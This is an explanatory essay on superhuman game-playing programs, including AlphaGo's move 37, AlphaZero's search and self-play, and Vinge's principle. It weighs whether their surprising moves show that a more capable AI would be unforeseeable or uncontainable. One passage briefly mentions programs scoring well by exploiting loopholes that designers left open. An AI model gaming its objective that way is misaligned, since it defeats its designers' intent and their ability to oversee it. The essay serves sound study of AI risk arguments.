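# Surprising Strategies of Superhuman Game-Playing AI as Evidence About Unforeseeable Behavior

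## How game-playing programs became superhuman, and the argument drawn from their surprises

Chess programs have beaten the best human players since 1997, and Go programs since 2016. In some of those games, the programs won with moves that expert onlookers had not expected. People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite these moves as evidence that nobody can foresee how an AI system more capable than humans would behave. Judging that inference requires knowing roughly how the programs choose their moves and exactly what the onlookers failed to foresee.

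### Chess, Go and the meaning of "superhuman"

In chess and Go, two players move in turn, both see the whole board, and chance plays no part. A chess player wins by trapping the enemy king. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* traces Go to China more than 2,500 years ago. Its players, Black and White, place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent surrounds and captures them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

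In principle, a player could find the best move by working through every possible continuation. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 35 legal moves per position over some 80 moves for chess, and about 250 over some 150 moves for Go. Those figures imply more than 10¹²³ sequences of moves in chess and about 10³⁶⁰ in Go, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Any player, human or machine, therefore has to judge positions without playing them out to the end and ignore most of the legal moves.

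IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and scored them with features that grandmasters and programmers had written by hand. It lost to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and beat him 3.5–2.5 in 1997. Go took longer, because Go players judge positions by notions such as "light" and "heavy" shapes, which nobody had managed to turn into rules that a program could use. AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Plaat (2026) recalls in the textbook *Learning to Play* that experts in computer games had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. In January 2017 a later version of AlphaGo won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

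A program is superhuman if it beats the best human players in ordinary games. It need not play perfectly, and it may have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit.

Top players seldom play long matches against programs, so researchers usually infer a program's strength from Elo ratings, which predict the score between two players from the gap in their ratings. A player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of the time. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates the strength of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The best human was rated 3845, and KataGo was rated about 4500 when it examined 512 positions, or "visits", before each move. With that gap, the standard Elo formula predicts that KataGo would win about 98% of games. With no search, the same network was rated about 2738, the level of a weak professional, and it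 passed the best humans at around 128 visits per move. The estimate relies on a chain of matches between programs and assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A will also beat C.

### How an AlphaZero-style program chooses a move

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by a single method, and KataGo follows much the same design. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe its parts. A policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability, which serves as a first guess at what is worth looking into. A value network takes a position and estimates how the game will end, on a scale from −1 (a sure loss) to +1 (a sure win). In AlphaZero the two are really two outputs of one neural network, while the original AlphaGo kept them apart.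 A tree search then uses both, in a loop:

1. Start from the position on the board and follow the most promising move, then the most promising reply, and so on, until the path reaches a position that the search has not examined before.
2. Run the networks on that position. Store the move probabilities for later use and read off the value.
3. Go back up the path. Add one visit to every move along it, and update each move's average value.
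4. When the budget of visits runs out, play the move that has the most visits.

What counts as "most promising" in step 1 decides where the visits go. The rule appears in full in the methods section of Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper on AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. At each position the search takes the move *a* with the highest score, where

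score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

- Q(a) is the average value of all the positions that the search has so far reached through move *a*. It starts at 0 for a move without visits.
- P(a) is the probability that the policy network gave to the move.
- n(a) is the number of visits the move has had, and N is the total for all moves from that position.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

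The part after the plus sign is a bonus for moves to which the policy network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely visited. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, because n(a) is in the denominator. N keeps rising, so the bonus slowly grows for every move the search passes over. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, in effect assuming that the opponent chooses moves the way the program does.

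For example, suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B, and c is 1. The policy network assigns a probability of 95% to A and 5% to B. The positions that follow A average +0.10, a slight edge, and those that follow B would average +0.50 if the search reached them.

| Visits so far | Score of A | Score of B | Next visit goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all to A) | 0.575 | 0.050 | A |
| 16 (all to A) | 0.324 | 0.200 | A |
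| 30 (all to A) | 0.268 | 0.274 | B |
| 31 (30 to A, 1 to B) | 0.271 | 0.639 | B |

The first 30 visits all go to A. Then B's bonus exceeds A's score, so the search visits B once, and the value network returns +0.50. Nearly all the remaining visits go to B. After 800 visits, the number AlphaZero used for each move in training, A has about 66 and B about 734. The program plays B, a move to which its policy network had assigned a probability of 5%. If the value network had returned −0.20 instead, the search would have gone straight back to A.

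Whether the program tries B also depends on the number of visits allowed. With 25 visits, it would never have tried B. If the policy network had given B a probability of one in a thousand, the search would have needed almost 12,000 visits before trying it once.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the journal version of the AlphaZero paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, includes an example from a game against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine (an engine is a program that plays a game or evaluates positions in it). The paper shows snapshots of AlphaZero's search taken between a hundred and a million simulations. AlphaZero considered pushing a pawn to c6 but ended up pushing a different pawn to d5.

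Using an average for Q departed from older practice. Deep Blue and the Stockfish of the time used alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and carries the value of the resulting line back to the starting position, so one large misjudgment deep in the tree can decide the move. Averaging over many positions tends to cancel errors, and Silver and colleagues offer this as a reason why AlphaZero could combine deep search with a neural network whose estimates are occasionally far off. AlphaZero also searched far fewer positions, about 60,000 a second against Stockfish's 60 million. In the 1,000-game match against Stockfish reported in the journal version, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

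### How self-play trains the networks

AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules and a network with random parameters. Everything else came from self-play, in which the program improves by playing against copies of itself. The tree search picks the moves for both sides. For every position the program stores two things: the share of visits that each move received, written π, and the final result of the game, written z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then nudges the network's parameters so as to reduce

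loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a small penalty on large parameters

The first term compares the value estimate v with what actually happened. The second compares the policy network's probabilities p with the search's visit shares. In the example above, the search gave B 92% of its visits, while the policy network had given it a probability of 5%. The second term comes to 2.75, and it would fall to 0.28 if the network matched the search exactly, so training pushes B's probability up. The next time a similar position arises, the search starts with B and can spend its visits looking further ahead. Because the search usually finds better moves than the network that guides it, training the network to match the search improves the network, and the next round of search starts from that improved network.

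Two details of training matter for the surprises. First, the program adds random noise to the move probabilities at the current position, so that even a move to which the network gives a low probability has some chance of a visit. In AlphaGo Zero the noise had a weight of one quarter. Second, in Go the result z records only who won. Unlike most human players, a program trained this way will take a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance of winning by fifty, as Scientific American points out for AlphaGo.

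The chess training run in the 2017 preprint took nine hours and 44 million games. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days, it beat that version 100 games to 0.

DeepMind first trained the original AlphaGo's policy network on 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server, until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time. Self-play then produced a stronger policy network that won more than 80% of its games against the first. Finally, DeepMind trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. For the search, however, Silver and colleagues used the network that imitated humans, because it worked better there. They guessed that this was because human players consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network had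 narrowed down to one. So in AlphaGo, P(a) was an estimate of how likely a strong human was to play the move. AlphaGo also judged positions partly by playing them out to the end with fast, rough moves and seeing who won, a step that AlphaGo Zero dropped.

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design only on human moves. This network picked the move a professional had played 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days of training. But the self-taught program became the stronger player within the first day. Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that it might be playing in a way different in kind from human play.

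### The argument

The argument uses a term from the AI safety literature. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" in a domain, relative to an observer, when the observer cannot hold all of the agent's possible strategies in mind and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do there. The term has nothing to do with physical containment. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the chessboard for a novice, who cannot imagine everything it might play, but perfectly containable for the same novice in the wider world. Some domains are so small that extra skill makes no difference. A perfect tic-tac-toe player, for example, can only draw against anyone who knows the basic strategies.

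In discussions of game-playing programs, "unforeseeable" can mean at least four things: nobody predicted the move, nobody predicted the outcome of the match, the program found a solution that didn't fit its designers' conception of the task, or it won by a strategy that nobody understands even afterwards. An event can be unforeseeable in one of these senses but not in another.

With that in hand, the argument from surprising moves runs as follows:

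1. Superhuman players choose winning moves that experts did not foresee.
2. They can do so because they are more skilled, so better preparation would not have helped the experts.
3. The open world, where no fixed list of rules and moves applies, offers far more options than a board.
4. So the strategies of a superhuman AI in the world cannot be listed in advance. It would be uncontainable there.

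Premise 1 is a claim about the historical record. The evidence for it consists of games for which some forecast exists, either what commentators expected at the time or the probability that a network trained on human moves gave to the move that followed. Plaat reports that commentators on AlphaGo's matches found a few of its moves highly surprising and that some called them beautiful and creative. The best known is move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol. The percentages for predicting professionals' moves are also evidence, but they measure only how often a program's first choice differs from a professional's, not whether the professional would have been surprised.

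Premise 2 makes a causal claim, so a list of surprising moves cannot support it alone. Part of the case for it is theoretical and rests on Vinge's principle, the claim that anyone who could predict exactly what a more skilled player will do would be just as skilled. The rest concerns what humans can do with more time and better tools, including whether they understand a move once they have seen it played. Yudkowsky uses the term "strong uncontainability" for the case in which they would not recognize the winning strategy as good even if someone showed it to them beforehand.

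Surprises from other sources also bear on premise 2. Yudkowsky grants that a program can be less competent than a human and still be unpredictable, because it searches where people have difficulty following, and he thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit that description. Wang and colleagues trained programs that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings but lose to amateurs. Another example is Lee Sedol's forecast that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0, or 4–1 on a bad day. He based it on the five published games against Fan Hui, and DeepMind had greatly improved the program since then. He was wrong about the outcome, and seeing some newer games might have corrected his forecast.

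Evidence for premise 3 is harder to identify, because nobody has counted the world's options to compare with Go's 250 moves per turn. The closest thing to data comes from simulations and video games in which programs scored well by using something the designers had unintentionally left possible. The difference in rules is also relevant. AlphaZero's search can work out exactly which position follows from any move because its designers supplied complete rules, but no such rulebook exists outside games. Yudkowsky adds that the real world contains every game and every computer, and is a much richer domain than any board.

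The claim in premise 4 has to be that people could not say in advance, with any precision, what such a system can and cannot do. "Listed" cannot mean a literal list, since nobody could write out everything a beginner might do at Go either. The relevant evidence is how much people can predict without knowing the moves: who will win, what the rules exclude, and how much difference extra skill can make in a given situation. The novice in Yudkowsky's example has no idea where the chess program will move next, but knows that it will not knock over the board.

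## Move 37 and other moves that experts did not expect

Lee Sedol and AlphaGo played the second game of their match in Seoul on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo played Black, and Lee resigned after 211 moves. AlphaGo's move 37 has become the standard example of a surprising strategy by a machine.

### Move 37

*AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) pointed out on the day of the game that AlphaGo had already departed from professional habits twice in the opening. At move 13, professionals would first have extended their position at the bottom of the board, but AlphaGo built one at the top. At move 15, it played a "peep", a move that threatens to cut the opponent's stones apart. Professionals usually save that peep for much later.

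Move 37 went on the right side of the board, on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth line. Go players call this a shoulder hit, and it presses the opponent's stone toward the edge. The opponent gets the territory underneath, and the player who makes the hit gets strength facing the center, which may or may not be valuable later. A hit on the fourth line gives away territory about two points deep along the edge, and a hit on the fifth gives away about three. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, says that Go players learn very young to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line.

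Fan Hui wrote, in a commentary that Plaat quotes, that many players who saw the move on their screens thought someone had put the stone in the wrong place. Michael Redmond, the professional commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it because he thought the position was an input error. According to Google Arts & Culture, one commentator double-checked his screens and then said the move might be original. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply. The American Go E-Journal (2016) reports that the professionals still could not tell who was ahead when AlphaGo's estimate already had it winning. In Kierulf's explanation, move 37 made sense of the early peep. Those two stones worked as a unit with move 29, and AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory in an area where it had seemed to be giving territory away.

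Move 37 was unforeseeable in the plainest sense, that nobody predicted it. The people whose reactions were recorded on video were among the best qualified in the world to predict such a move.

### Where "1 in 10,000" comes from

Nearly every retelling of Move 37 includes a figure for how unlikely it was, but the descriptions of that figure vary. Google DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*, says that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of "being used", without saying by whom. In the Google Arts & Culture piece, Fan Hui attributes the figure to AlphaGo's own calculations and describes it as the chance that a player would select the move. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) specifies a human professional.

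If Fan Hui's version is right, 1 in 10,000 is most likely the probability that AlphaGo's human-imitating policy network gave to the move. The figure would then be little direct evidence about professionals, because the network's training games came from an online server whose data the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues describes as amateur games.

It is also unclear how far to trust the network on moves this rare. It guesses human moves correctly 57% of the time, but that does not show whether people play the moves it rates at 1 in 10,000 about that often. Checking this would mean collecting a very large number of such moves and counting how often people played them. No such check appears in these accounts. We can therefore conclude little more from the figure than that the move was very unlikely according to a network that imitates human players.

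A low probability also makes it harder for the program to find the move. In the two-move example given earlier for the search formula, the program would first try a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 after about a million visits, although AlphaGo's real settings were different. Fan Hui later examined the game's data at DeepMind and found that AlphaGo had not been considering the move a few turns earlier. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that a high estimate of the move's value must have outweighed its low probability. That estimate probably came from the value network, which had learned from self-play, because the fast playouts AlphaGo also used to judge positions imitated human moves. Bailey adds that training involved a lot of randomness, so a second AlphaGo trained in the same way on the same human games might never have explored such positions and could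 have played something else.

### What stronger engines make of it

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzes the game with KataGo, which is much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first, then played the same shoulder hit as AlphaGo.

More recent KataGo networks give move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search. This weakens the idea that AlphaGo found the move by calculating deeper than a human could. The follow-ups are not especially complicated. Professionals in 2016 did not recognize that the resulting shapes were worth having, which a modern network can judge without search.

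Engine analysis also suggests that the move was somewhat less important than its reputation implies. The engines rate several alternatives as about equally good and Lee's reply as sound, and their estimate of who is winning hardly changes over these few moves. Google DeepMind calls the move "pivotal", and Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder, has written of its decisive role. The evidence supports the weaker claim that it was a very good move, that almost no human would have played it at the time, and that AlphaGo would probably have won the game without it.

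### Move 78

Three days later, in game 4, Lee had White and was behind when he played move 78, a wedge between black stones near the middle of the board. This time AlphaGo made the mistake, replying badly at move 79, and it resigned after move 180. Redmond called the wedge "really brilliant", and it became known as "God's Touch". Google DeepMind gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same as move 37.

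Because AlphaGo's search used the same policy network for the opponent's moves, it would have explored a reply rated at 1 in 10,000 very little before Lee played it. AlphaGo then answered in about a minute, its usual time. In the Go forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Solomon argues that an answer one point away would have left Lee worse off. Another participant reports that a professional who was watching had not seen that answer either. Hassabis tweeted during the game that the mistake came at move 79 and that AlphaGo only registered it around move 87.

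Lee's wedge complicates the use of move 37 as evidence. The same network gave both moves the same low probability, though the stronger player made move 37 and the weaker player made the wedge. A very surprising winning move may therefore show only that the opponent, human or machine, had a gap in its knowledge of that position. It does not prove that the player is beyond the opponent's understanding.

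Move 78 also shows how limited the forecast was, because the network DeepMind had built to predict human moves assigned almost no probability to the most important human move of the match.

### New patterns in Go

Repeated departures from customary play are better evidence than single moves because they are harder to explain by luck or hindsight. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* (2017) describes several such departures by later versions of the program.

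In one game AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line. According to a Go proverb, playing on the fourth line brings influence, the third brings territory, and the second brings only defeat. AlphaGo's six stones secured just 4 points of territory and made White strong, but they also kept White's groups apart. AlphaGo then wore down White's influence from both sides and won.

In a "3-3 invasion", a player invades a corner at the point three lines from each edge and takes the territory there. Textbooks discouraged this in the opening because the standard continuation makes the opponent too strong on the outside. AlphaGo invaded early but left out the last exchanges of that continuation, which made the corner slightly less safe but let the opponent gain much less. Experts already knew the move but were wrong about what had to follow it.

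Some of AlphaGo's self-play games were even stranger. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan assures readers that White's move 20 in one game is not a misprint.

AlphaGo Zero is a cleaner test because it trained without human games. Silver and colleagues tracked which corner sequences, called joseki, appeared during its training. After ten hours the program favored a weak corner move. By 47 hours it most often chose a 3-3 invasion that professionals also play, and it later replaced that with a variation they had not known. Over the three days of training it rediscovered five common human joseki, but it ultimately preferred new variants. Silver recalls that in a longer, 40-day run the program similarly found the sequences humans had developed over centuries, then discarded some. Professionals have since adopted some of the replacements.

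A forecaster who knew only human Go would have predicted much of what AlphaGo Zero did as it improved, because much of human corner play was sound enough for a program starting from random moves to arrive at it independently. The forecaster would have been wrong about the refinements it made at the end. The researchers were also surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned "ladders" only late in training, since beginners learn early about these zigzag capturing sequences that can run across the whole board.

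### Chess, backgammon and poker

AlphaZero's chess surprised people mainly by its style. It gave up pawns, and sometimes pieces, for advantages that took many moves to show, such as an enemy king with nowhere to go. It also often pushed its rook pawns, the ones on the outermost files, deep into the opponent's position. Strong players already knew both ideas, but they were struck by how often AlphaZero relied on them and how long it would go without a return. Unlike the evidence from move 37, these observations describe a general tendency and include no forecast about any one move. AlphaZero drew most of its games against Stockfish, 839 of 1,000.

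The oldest well-known case comes from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro of IBM built in the early 1990s and trained by self-play. For some opening rolls, such as a 4 and a 1, experts had long preferred to leave a single checker exposed on a valuable point, hoping to cover it on the next turn. TD-Gammon instead separated its two rearmost checkers. Analysis supported the program's choice, and experts changed their play. TD-Gammon improved on expert play in this class of decisions even though it was roughly equal to the experts overall and not clearly superhuman. One version finished a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie one point behind.

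Poker players cannot see each other's hands. In 2017 the program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Dharna and colleagues single out its aggressive "overbets", bets larger than the pot, which top players did not use in that way at the time. Pluribus later beat professionals at the six-player game and also used unusual bet sizes. Some of this unpredictability is deliberate, because a good poker strategy has to randomize its actions to keep opponents from inferring a player's cards from the bets. Someone with a complete copy of the strategy could therefore give the exact odds of each action on a given hand, but could not predict which one the program would choose. The overbets surprised experts because they had not expected the strategy to give them those odds.

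### Measuring surprise

"Surprising" needs a forecaster. If a forecaster gave probability p to what then happened, the surprisal of the event is

surprisal = −log₂ p

and the unit is the bit. An event that the forecaster rated at 50% has a surprisal of 1 bit, one rated at 25% has 2 bits, and a certainty has 0. For a probability of 1 in 10,000 the result is about 13.3 bits, slightly more than the surprisal of a fair coin landing heads 13 times in a row.

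There are three forecasters to consider for move 37. The first knows only the rules of Go and spreads the probability evenly over the empty points, of which there were about 325 after 36 stones had been played.

| Forecaster | Probability given to move 37 | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows only the rules | 1 in 325 | 8.3 bits |
| AlphaGo's network, trained on human games | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
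| A recent KataGo network, without search | about 1 in 4 | 2 bits |

The beginner's probability for this move is about 30 times that of AlphaGo's network. Over a whole game the beginner would do far worse, since the trained network is often right about ordinary moves and the beginner almost never is. But knowledge of human play was a handicap on this move, because it had led both the network and the professionals to rule out the fifth line. This is somewhat more worrying than the case of a forecaster who lacks information and knows it, because a confident forecaster has no reason to prepare for being wrong.

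In the last row, the move that shocked experts in 2016 is nearly routine for a forecaster with better judgment. This matters for the argument from surprising moves because the 13.3 bits measure the distance between AlphaGo's play and one particular forecaster's expectations, rather than a fixed property of the move. Surprisal figures can't show whether humans could have closed that distance in advance.

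### How many rare moves to expect

A single 1-in-10,000 event in a long match is not necessarily strong evidence that something unusual is going on.

Banks (2016) puts the typical number of legal moves in Go at about 200. Suppose, purely for illustration, that on every turn 200 legal moves each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a handful of sensible moves share the remaining 98%. Now take a player who follows these probabilities exactly and so contains no surprises at all for the forecaster in the long run. On each turn, the chance that this player makes one of the 1-in-10,000 moves is

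200 × 1/10,000 = 2%

and over 500 turns the expected number is

500 × 2% = 10.

AlphaGo made roughly 500 moves in the five games against Lee. The chance that none of 500 moves would have a 1-in-10,000 label is only about 1 in 24,000. On these numbers, anyone who searched the games afterwards for such a move should expect to find several, even if AlphaGo played just like the humans it had learned from.

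This result depends heavily on the assumption that each of the 200 moves had a probability of 1 in 10,000. Most legal moves in Go are terrible, and a good forecaster would give many of them a much lower probability. If each had a probability of 1 in a million, the expected number over 500 turns would fall from 10 to 0.1. The real figure depends on how the network spread its probability over unlikely moves, which nobody seems to have checked.

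The calculation also ignores quality, and move 37 is stronger evidence once quality is considered. Hassabis says in the Google Arts & Culture piece that anyone can play an original move by playing at random. A 1-in-10,000 move by a human is usually a mistake. If only one in a hundred of these rare moves were good (again an assumed number), the ten expected in 500 turns would include 0.1 good ones. A move that was both extremely unlikely and as good as any other on the board is therefore real evidence that AlphaGo's judgment differed from that of the players it had imitated. But Lee also played one such move in his own 500 or so turns in the match.

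A fairer test would include every move AlphaGo and Lee made, not just the famous ones. It would compute the surprisal of each move under a network that imitates humans, then compare the two players' averages.

### How often programs and experts agree

The closest published figures are in the AlphaGo Zero paper, where the self-taught network matched professional moves 49.0% of the time and the network trained on human games matched them 54.3% of the time. The second network was trained only to predict human moves, but it still missed almost half of them because in many positions several moves are about equally good and players choose differently. Compared with that baseline, the self-taught network disagreed with professionals about five percentage points more often.

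So the program often chose different moves from the professionals, but very few of those differences resembled move 37. The comparison has two limits. The 49.0% figure describes the network without search, while AlphaGo Zero used search to choose its moves in games. The figure also comes from positions that human professionals had reached, and the two may agree less in the positions that arise in AlphaGo Zero's own games.

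*Very simple statistical evidence that AlphaGo has exceeded human limits* (2020) looks at whole games instead, measuring how far apart successive stones land in 73,522 professional games from 1940 to 2017, a large collection of online games and 55 games that AlphaGo played against itself. Professionals jumped to distant parts of the board slightly more often than ordinary players, and the gap between AlphaGo and the humans was larger. The measure is crude and does not show whether the moves were good, and 55 games is a small sample. But the comparison does not depend on anyone picking out a memorable move, and it suggests that AlphaGo's play differed from human play throughout the game.

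People use such differences to look for cheating in online Go. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) examines a game in which Black, probably with an engine's help, beat a professional. Few humans could have considered moves 31 and 35, and most would have found the whole sequence from 39 to 51 unthinkable. All of these moves were KataGo's first recommendations. Black's estimated chance of winning climbed to 99% with almost no drops. The game had far more surprises than one per match, but the paper presents it as perhaps its most obvious case, so that rate cannot be taken as typical.

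### Surprises that were mistakes

The moves discussed so far all turned out well, but spectators cannot always tell at the time whether a move is good. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) describes an early AlphaGo move in game 5 that "looked like a mistake, but could have been a creative and effective new move". Professionals would have called it a mistake before they had seen move 37.

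When AlphaGo was losing, it also played bad moves that were very hard to predict. Mile Gu, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, gave an explanation that 9to5Google quoted after game 4. When every sensible move probably led to a loss, the moves with the best estimated chance of winning were those that would reverse the game unless the opponent found the one correct reply. A strong opponent finds that reply, so the move just loses points.

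The best-known story of this kind is about Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov. In *Chasm of comprehension*, Wei repeats the legend that programming glitches made Deep Blue play a random move in game 1 of the 1997 match and another in game 2, and that these moves threw Kasparov off. Wei cites no source.

In an interview for the statistician Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, said that a bug caused the program's 44th move in game 1, a rook move with no evident purpose in a losing position. He said the program had failed to settle on a move and chose one at random. Campbell was in a position to know, but this is one engineer's recollection 15 years later, and it covers game 1, which Kasparov won.

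The evidence that a glitch occurred in game 2, or that a bug caused Kasparov to lose the match, is much weaker. Kasparov's remarks after the match, which Wei quotes, concern game 2, which he resigned in a drawn position. He said he missed the draw because the computer had played so brilliantly that he assumed it would not have allowed one. His remarks are evidence that he overestimated Deep Blue, but not that it played random moves.

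Deep Blue had surprised Kasparov for nearly the opposite reason in the first game of their 1996 match. It gave up a pawn for a better position, and he was stunned because the move looked so human. He had thought that computers counted material and could not judge long-term changes in a position. His forecast failed because his picture of how the program chose its moves was out of date, which is a more ordinary failure than the one people usually have in mind when they cite move 37.

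## Predicting who will win without predicting the moves

Deep Blue's engineers knew how their machine chose its moves, but none of them could have predicted the moves it would play against Kasparov. They knew only that its moves would be aimed at winning. People who reason about systems more capable than themselves are often fairly confident about the outcome but know little about the steps that will lead to it.

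### Vinge's principle

The idea is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The entry *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, quotes his account of trying to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Anyone who could work out the character's ideas would already be as clever as the character.

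A companion entry, Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, makes this a claim about agents in general. In a domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. For chess, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose you could name, for any position, the exact move Deep Blue would play.
2. Then you could play that move yourself whenever you reached the position.
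3. You would therefore play chess at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. You do not play that well, so you cannot name its move in every position.

The conclusion is about predicting the exact move in every position without a machine's help, and it applies only in complicated domains, not in simple ones like tic-tac-toe. It does not establish how many moves you would get wrong.

If a player is much better than you, you will fail to predict some of its moves, but failing to predict a player's moves does not show that the player is better. Even networks trained on human Go games miss nearly half of professionals' moves. A player who chooses moves at random loses, yet is harder to predict than a professional.

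### Kasparov, Mr. G and the drive to the airport

Even if you cannot predict a strong player's moves, your belief in the player's strength can help you predict who will win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. Asked to guess the next move, he would look for the best one he could find, whichever player was to move. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his forecast of the result, where he puts most of the probability on a win for Kasparov.

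In his other example, he is in an unfamiliar city and a friend is driving him to the airport. At each intersection, he cannot predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight. But he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and took a completely different route. He is confident because he believes that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough.

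"Vingean uncertainty" is Arbital's term for becoming less sure of a program's exact actions, but more sure of the outcome, as you come to think it more capable. Elo ratings quantify how sure you can be of the outcome. The stronger player's expected score is 75% at a gap of 200 points, 91% at 400 and 99% at 800. A spectator who knows the two ratings can make these forecasts without knowing how the pieces move.

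Predicting the outcome this way requires knowing the goal. If the friend secretly wanted Yudkowsky to miss his flight, the friend's driving skill would make arrival less likely. Similarly, if somebody swapped the scores for wins and losses when training an AlphaZero-style program, the same method would produce a program that was very good at getting itself checkmated. A forecaster who knew only that the program was extremely capable would wrongly bet on it to win.

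Smaller errors about the goal cause smaller errors in the forecast. Someone who thought AlphaGo was trying to win by as much territory as possible would have predicted the winner correctly but overestimated the margin. Games at least have rules that define winning, which real-world situations seldom have.

### RandomBlue

Arbital uses a thought experiment to show that confidence in Deep Blue's victory cannot come from forecasts of its moves. On every turn, you write down a probability for each of Deep Blue's legal moves. Your probabilities can be perfectly calibrated even if you know almost nothing. If there are 20 legal moves and you give each 5%, exactly one will be played, so moves you rated at 5% will happen 5% of the time.

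A hypothetical second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the probabilities you assigned to Deep Blue's moves. On any turn, your forecast is the same for both players. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

Suppose your forecast is decent but leaves a 10% chance each turn for moves that would lose the game. You leave it there because you cannot tell those moves from brilliant ones. Deep Blue mostly can, so it avoids them. RandomBlue plays one of them every ten turns on average, and its chance of getting through 40 turns without one is

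0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5%.

A better forecaster produces a better RandomBlue. If you could cut the chance of a losing move to 1% per turn, the chance of playing 40 turns without one would rise to 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. To raise that to nearly 100%, you would have to recognize nearly every losing move, which would make you a very strong player yourself, as Vinge's principle implies.

An AlphaZero-style program that plays from its policy network alone, without tree search, is close to RandomBlue. The network learns to match the search, so the program picks its moves from a forecast of what it would play with search. By Wang and colleagues' ratings for KataGo, the network without search would almost never beat the full program at 512 visits per move.

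### Why the same unlikely move can be good or bad news

Suppose you are playing Deep Blue and it has two options, a quiet move that keeps the game even and a queen sacrifice. You think there is a 10% chance that the sacrifice wins by force. Otherwise it simply loses the queen and the game. Deep Blue can calculate much further than you, so you expect it to play the sacrifice whenever it works, and to misjudge and play an unsound one only 1% of the time. Your forecast for the sacrifice is then

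0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 10.9%.

RandomBlue, in the same position, also sacrifices its queen 10.9% of the time, but it does so whether or not the sacrifice works. If a quiet move gives either player a 50% chance, the numbers come out like this:

| Opponent | Its chance of winning before it moves | Its chance after it sacrifices the queen |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 55% | 92% |
| RandomBlue | 46% | 10% |

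The two sacrifices have the same surprisal, about 3.2 bits, but Deep Blue's should make you consider resigning, while RandomBlue's should encourage you. When Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, the best explanation is that it calculated something you missed, because otherwise it would have chosen a move you had rated higher. RandomBlue plays such a move only because of a random draw, so you have no reason to revise your low opinion of the move.

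The strength of this inference depends on how much you trust the program. If Murray Campbell correctly remembers the bug in the first game of 1997, Deep Blue behaved like RandomBlue for one turn. An onlooker who applied the usual rule would have wrongly assumed that its rook move came from deep calculation. The 92% in the table depends on the assumption that Deep Blue plays unsound sacrifices only 1% of the time. If it did so 20% of the time, the figure would be 36%.

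### Yampolskiy's impossibility proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a version of Vinge's principle as a formal result. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives, even if we know its final goals. The proof proceeds by contradiction:

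1. Assume that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. A person who can predict those decisions can also make them.
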